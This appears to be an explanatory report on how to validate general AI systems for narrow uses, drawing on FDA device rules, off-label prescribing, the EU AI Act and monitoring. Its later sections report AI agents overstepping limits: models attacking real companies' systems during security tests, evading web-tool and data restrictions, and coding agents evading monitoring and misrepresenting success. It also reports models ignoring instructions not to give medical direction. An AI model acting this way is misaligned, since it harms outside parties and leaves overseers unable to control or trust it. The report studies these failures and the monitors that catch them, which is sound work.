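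Every change under the plan must pass all of its tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic. Data from a new source, such as another glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly. If a change goes beyond the plan, UpDoc must determine whether the change needs a new clearance. None of the five categories covers replacing the model behind the conversation.

The plan's interface changes include support for languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. This is a modest change if it involves only translating buttons and instructions, but a bigger one if the agent must also understand spoken blood sugar readings in Mandarin, since AI models can perform very differently across languages. The plan requires testing with users where the risk calls for it, so UpDoc could detect poor performance in a new language before release if it tested the conversation as well as the screens.

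A similar plan for a general assistant would be harder to write. UpDoc can require a perfect result because each dosing test has one right answer, which correct software will produce every time. The hospital's urgency advice comes from a model that occasionally fails, so a test that allows no errors would, as explained earlier, reject some versions that are well within the hospital's limit. The hospital and its regulator would have to agree beforehand on how many errors to allow, and what kinds.

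### Open-ended inputs and changing models

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory meeting, describes how generative AI strains this system. One problem is that nobody can specify, or fully test, the range of inputs patients will type into a chat, whereas Aidoc could specify adult CT scans with slices between 0.5 and 5 millimetres thick.

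Drug researchers also test only a sample of patients and assume that others are biologically similar enough to respond the same way. That assumption sometimes fails, as it did for colorectal tumours, but decades of medical research help doctors guess where it will fail. Testers know much less about which requests a language model will treat alike, because even a slight rewording can change its answer.

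Generative AI's output can also go beyond its intended use. The FDA gives the example of software that summarises a patient's visit and adds a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned. By contrast, a doctor has to decide to prescribe a drug outside its indications, and a surgeon has to decide to correct short sight with a laser that the agency cleared for cutting tissue. For generative AI, a maker's statement of intended use is therefore also a claim about how the system behaves, which testers have to check.

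This also complicates comparisons with earlier devices. The FDA thinks a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from an older device without generative AI, even if both had the same intended use. Its maker then could not rely on the older device's clearance. Aidoc avoided the problem by limiting its model to flagging images, and UpDoc by using fixed dosing rules. A hospital assistant that writes its own advice could not use either approach.

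Frequent updates may be the hardest part of general AI to fit into this kind of validation. Pembrolizumab stayed the same drug as the evidence grew from 149 patients to 504, so the later results could confirm the earlier ones. But if a hospital checks 1,000 conversations a month and the vendor replaces the model every two months, the hospital will collect only 2,000 of the 3,000 conversations it needs for each version. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that keeps changing after its release.

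The FDA is also testing a looser approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. As with monitoring after sale, the pilot may reveal some failures only after patients have encountered them.

Medical regulation is therefore a good guide for a company that turns a general model into a product with a short list of uses. Aidoc could test 11 findings, and a hospital could test three jobs. The approach suits a public assistant poorly because the FDA's requirements depend on what a maker says its product is for. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's oversight, even though many people consult them about their health.

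## Whether a general system stays within the uses it was tested for

A safety claim about one use protects people only while they keep to that use. Suppose the hospital's assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 requests within its tested uses and on 1 in 20 outside them (the figures are invented). If 5% of requests fall outside, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.35%

Nearly three-quarters of these failures come from uses that nobody tested. The hospital's claim is still true, but it covers only the rest.

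People can use a product in ways it wasn't tested for, and a general AI system can also go beyond its tested uses on its own, for instance by acting on computers unrelated to its task.

### Off-label prescribing

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug outside its indication, which is called off-label use. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* estimates that 25% of prescription drug uses among Americans living outside institutions were off-label, even with a broad definition of indicated use. In 54% of uses, the patient had a contraindication, a reason not to take the drug. Only a third of uses had an indication and no contraindication.

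Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, measured the harm from off-label use among 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Their clinics used an electronic record in which doctors could note why they prescribed each drug and how the treatment turned out. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

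Patients had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 months of on-label treatment and 19.7 per 10,000 months off-label. These rates imply that off-label drugs accounted for about a tenth of treatment time and roughly one in seven adverse events. After adjustment for other differences, off-label uses without strong evidence had a 54% higher risk than on-label uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence had a 10% higher risk, but the margin of error ran from 12% lower to 38% higher, so the study found no clear difference.

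The result only partly supports narrow approval. Patients seem to have been safer when there was good evidence for a use, whether or not a regulator had put that use on the label. A ban on all off-label prescribing would have stopped some uses that were about as safe as the approved ones. But four in five off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, so most of the prescriptions it stopped would have been poorly supported.

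The study was not randomized, so patients who took a drug off-label may have been sicker in ways that the adjustment missed. It also counted harms but not benefits. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found no overall difference in adverse reactions among 230 children at an Italian hospital, where they followed 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of other prescriptions. But only 71 prescriptions led to a reaction, so these data do not rule out an increase as large as the one in Quebec.

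A hospital could apply the Quebec result to its assistant by checking the evidence for a new use, not just whether the vendor listed it. It can't rely on users to do this. A doctor who prescribes off-label has training, can read the label and is accountable for the decision. A patient using a chatbot usually can't tell which questions anyone has tested, because the answers are all equally fluent.

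### Medical advice despite instructions

The simplest way to keep a general model within its uses is to tell it what they are. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested this on GPT-4 and Llama-3. The prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. Without that authorisation, it could support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

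The researchers then asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from someone who was "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. They ran five scenarios five times each, first with the short prompt and then with one that added 48 examples from FDA guidance. This table gives the share of responses that broke the rules by directing diagnosis or treatment:

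| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

A tester who asked only about preventive care would have concluded that both models kept to their instructions, although with the short prompt Llama-3 began to break them in four of those responses before replacing its text with a refusal. The 48 examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies, and Llama-3 gave in to the intern more often with them than without. Each figure comes from only 25 responses, and both models are old, so the rates for a current assistant could be very different. The hospital could find out cheaply by running the same kind of test on its own system.

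Breaking the rules was sometimes right. Some of the advice, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose, is what any bystander should hear. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. A boundary that forbids all emergency advice could still make a system less safe, so the hospital's list of conditions permits "call an ambulance" and excludes any further advice.

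### Disclaimers under US law

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Weissman and colleagues explain that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers say the models are not for medical advice. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of physicians nevertheless used AI in their practice in 2026, much of it on consumer tools that nobody had validated as medical devices.

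A separate rule exempts some software that is intended for medical use. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the conditions, one of which is that the software makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. A chatbot that advises patients doesn't meet this condition, so its maker has to rely on the claim that it isn't intended for medical use.

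The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revised guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

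The FDA's earlier guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of that language but left at least one passage that still excludes such software from the exemption. In the experiment on GPT-4 and Llama-3, urgency alone might therefore no longer make some of the emergency responses device-like, but the models still broke their instructions.

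The revision did not change the role of the maker's stated purpose. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises companies that intended use and marketing still determine much of their regulatory risk. This gives companies an awkward incentive to disclaim uses. A company that advertises an assistant for advice on how urgently to seek care may have to show the FDA that the advice is safe, while a company that sells the same assistant with a disclaimer may not, even if just as many patients ask it about chest pain.

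Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should intervene when a product's disclaimer doesn't match what the product does. They consider ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical device because they think its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. Their argument is stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for a general chatbot. If a regulator inferred intended use from everything a product can do, a general model would have thousands of intended uses, and its developer would need evidence for each.

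### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also starts from what a provider says its system is for, but gives disclaimers less weight. Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a regulator can determine from advertisements, sales materials and technical documents as well as the instructions.

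The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote it. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

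The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. Such a provider might be unable to advertise its product for every use without taking on the duties that come with high-risk uses.

A provider can still exclude these uses if it does so consistently. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) explains that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. On this reading, a provider that excludes recruitment in all its materials could avoid the high-risk class even if some employers ignore the exclusion. The classification would then be a poor guide to how people use the product.

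The Act deals with part of this gap by moving the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the hospital buys a general assistant whose provider has properly excluded medical uses, then sets it up to triage emergency patients, the hospital may take on those duties. The hospital knows its patients, but it may not have the information about the model that it needs to meet the duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when the transfer applies.

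The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that a final version was due by the end of the year. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has also postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission's delay in producing the guidelines played a key role in speeding up that law.

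### Agents that acted outside their tests

An agent can go beyond the uses it was tested for even when no user gives it a new one. Claude models did this in the four incidents described earlier, when they broke into outside companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the mistaken internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

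Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In its revised account, the company describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, or willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

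To test these explanations, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but continued in most of the reruns.

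The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, so the exercises lacked the written list of conditions that an operational design domain would provide. Such a list might have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded to information about authorisation, but the results for Mythos 5 suggest that a list would not always be enough.

The models could reach real systems because of the mistaken connection, and they kept going because of how they reasoned. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but also that a model should behave well when such a safeguard fails. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was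 simulated, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, or evaded the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

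In September, Anthropic said the behaviour in the four serious incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The October cases don't contradict this, because they were much less severe. But some of them arose in internal use, so the tendency to work around a restriction also appears outside hacking exercises.

Data from ordinary work suggest the same. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of agents misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so rates may differ for other users.

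### Contract terms, technical limits and monitoring

The hospital can try to keep its assistant within the tested uses through contracts, technical limits or monitoring. Contract terms set out what the parties agreed and who may be liable for a breach, and they give a provider grounds to close an account. They don't show how often anyone breaks them, so they don't support a claim that fewer than 2% of conversations fall outside the tested uses.

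Technical limits can provide much better evidence if they make the excluded action impossible. For example, UpDoc's fixed dosing rules prevent its language model from inventing a dose, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting and testing the software. An instruction to a model is a much weaker limit, as the experiment with GPT-4 and Llama-3 showed.

Restricting a model's sources falls somewhere between the two. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof. Valmed, a decision-support tool that received European approval as a medical device in 2025. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search for answers in a curated database of guidelines and published research. Testers can therefore check a known body of material, but a doctor can still ask about a kind of patient the testers left out.

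Someone also has to test the limit itself. The security exercises were supposed to have no internet access, and trying to connect from inside the environment before each run could have revealed the mistake. The models that evaded the limits of their web tool show that testers also have to try indirect routes. If the hospital's assistant may suggest doses but not order drugs, testers should check whether it can place an order through email or another program on the same computer.

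Monitoring is the only one of these methods that observes what people and models actually do, and it can also block an action in progress. When Anthropic ran its monitors on records of the three main incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A filter that blocks dangerous actions in some of its products would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Monitors should therefore also check evidence that the model didn't write, such as network records. These results cover only incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so they don't show how many unknown ones the monitors would miss.

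Monitoring can also measure how much use falls outside the boundary. The hospital decided that its claim about urgency advice would end if more than 2% of a week's conversations fell outside its list. If staff read 150 randomly chosen conversations and find none outside the list, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the share is below 2%. But if the true share is 1%, they will still find at least one such conversation 78% of the time, so they need a larger sample to tell whether a week is over the limit.

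An automatic classifier could check every conversation, but the hospital would have to correct for its mistakes. Let *F* be the share of conversations it flags, *a* the share of outside conversations it catches, and *b* the share of permitted conversations it flags by mistake. The true share outside the list is then

*s* = (*F* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the classifier flags 6.7% of conversations, catches 90% of those outside the list and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The true share outside the list is then 2%, right at the hospital's limit. If the classifier wrongly flags 6%, the same 6.7% implies a true share of only 0.8%. A small error in the estimate of *b* could change whether the claim still holds, so staff would have to keep reading a sample of conversations to check the estimate.

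Records of use can also show whether the original tests were realistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. Anthropic's audits, by contrast, missed the misbehaviour behind the four incidents, so the hospital can't assume that its own tests will overstate the risk.

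Monitoring works only where someone can see how the system is used. A hospital can review conversations in its own app, subject to patients' privacy, but not what patients ask a public chatbot at home. Once a developer releases a model's parameters for download, people can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can still state permitted uses in a licence, but it has no direct way to measure how often people keep to them.
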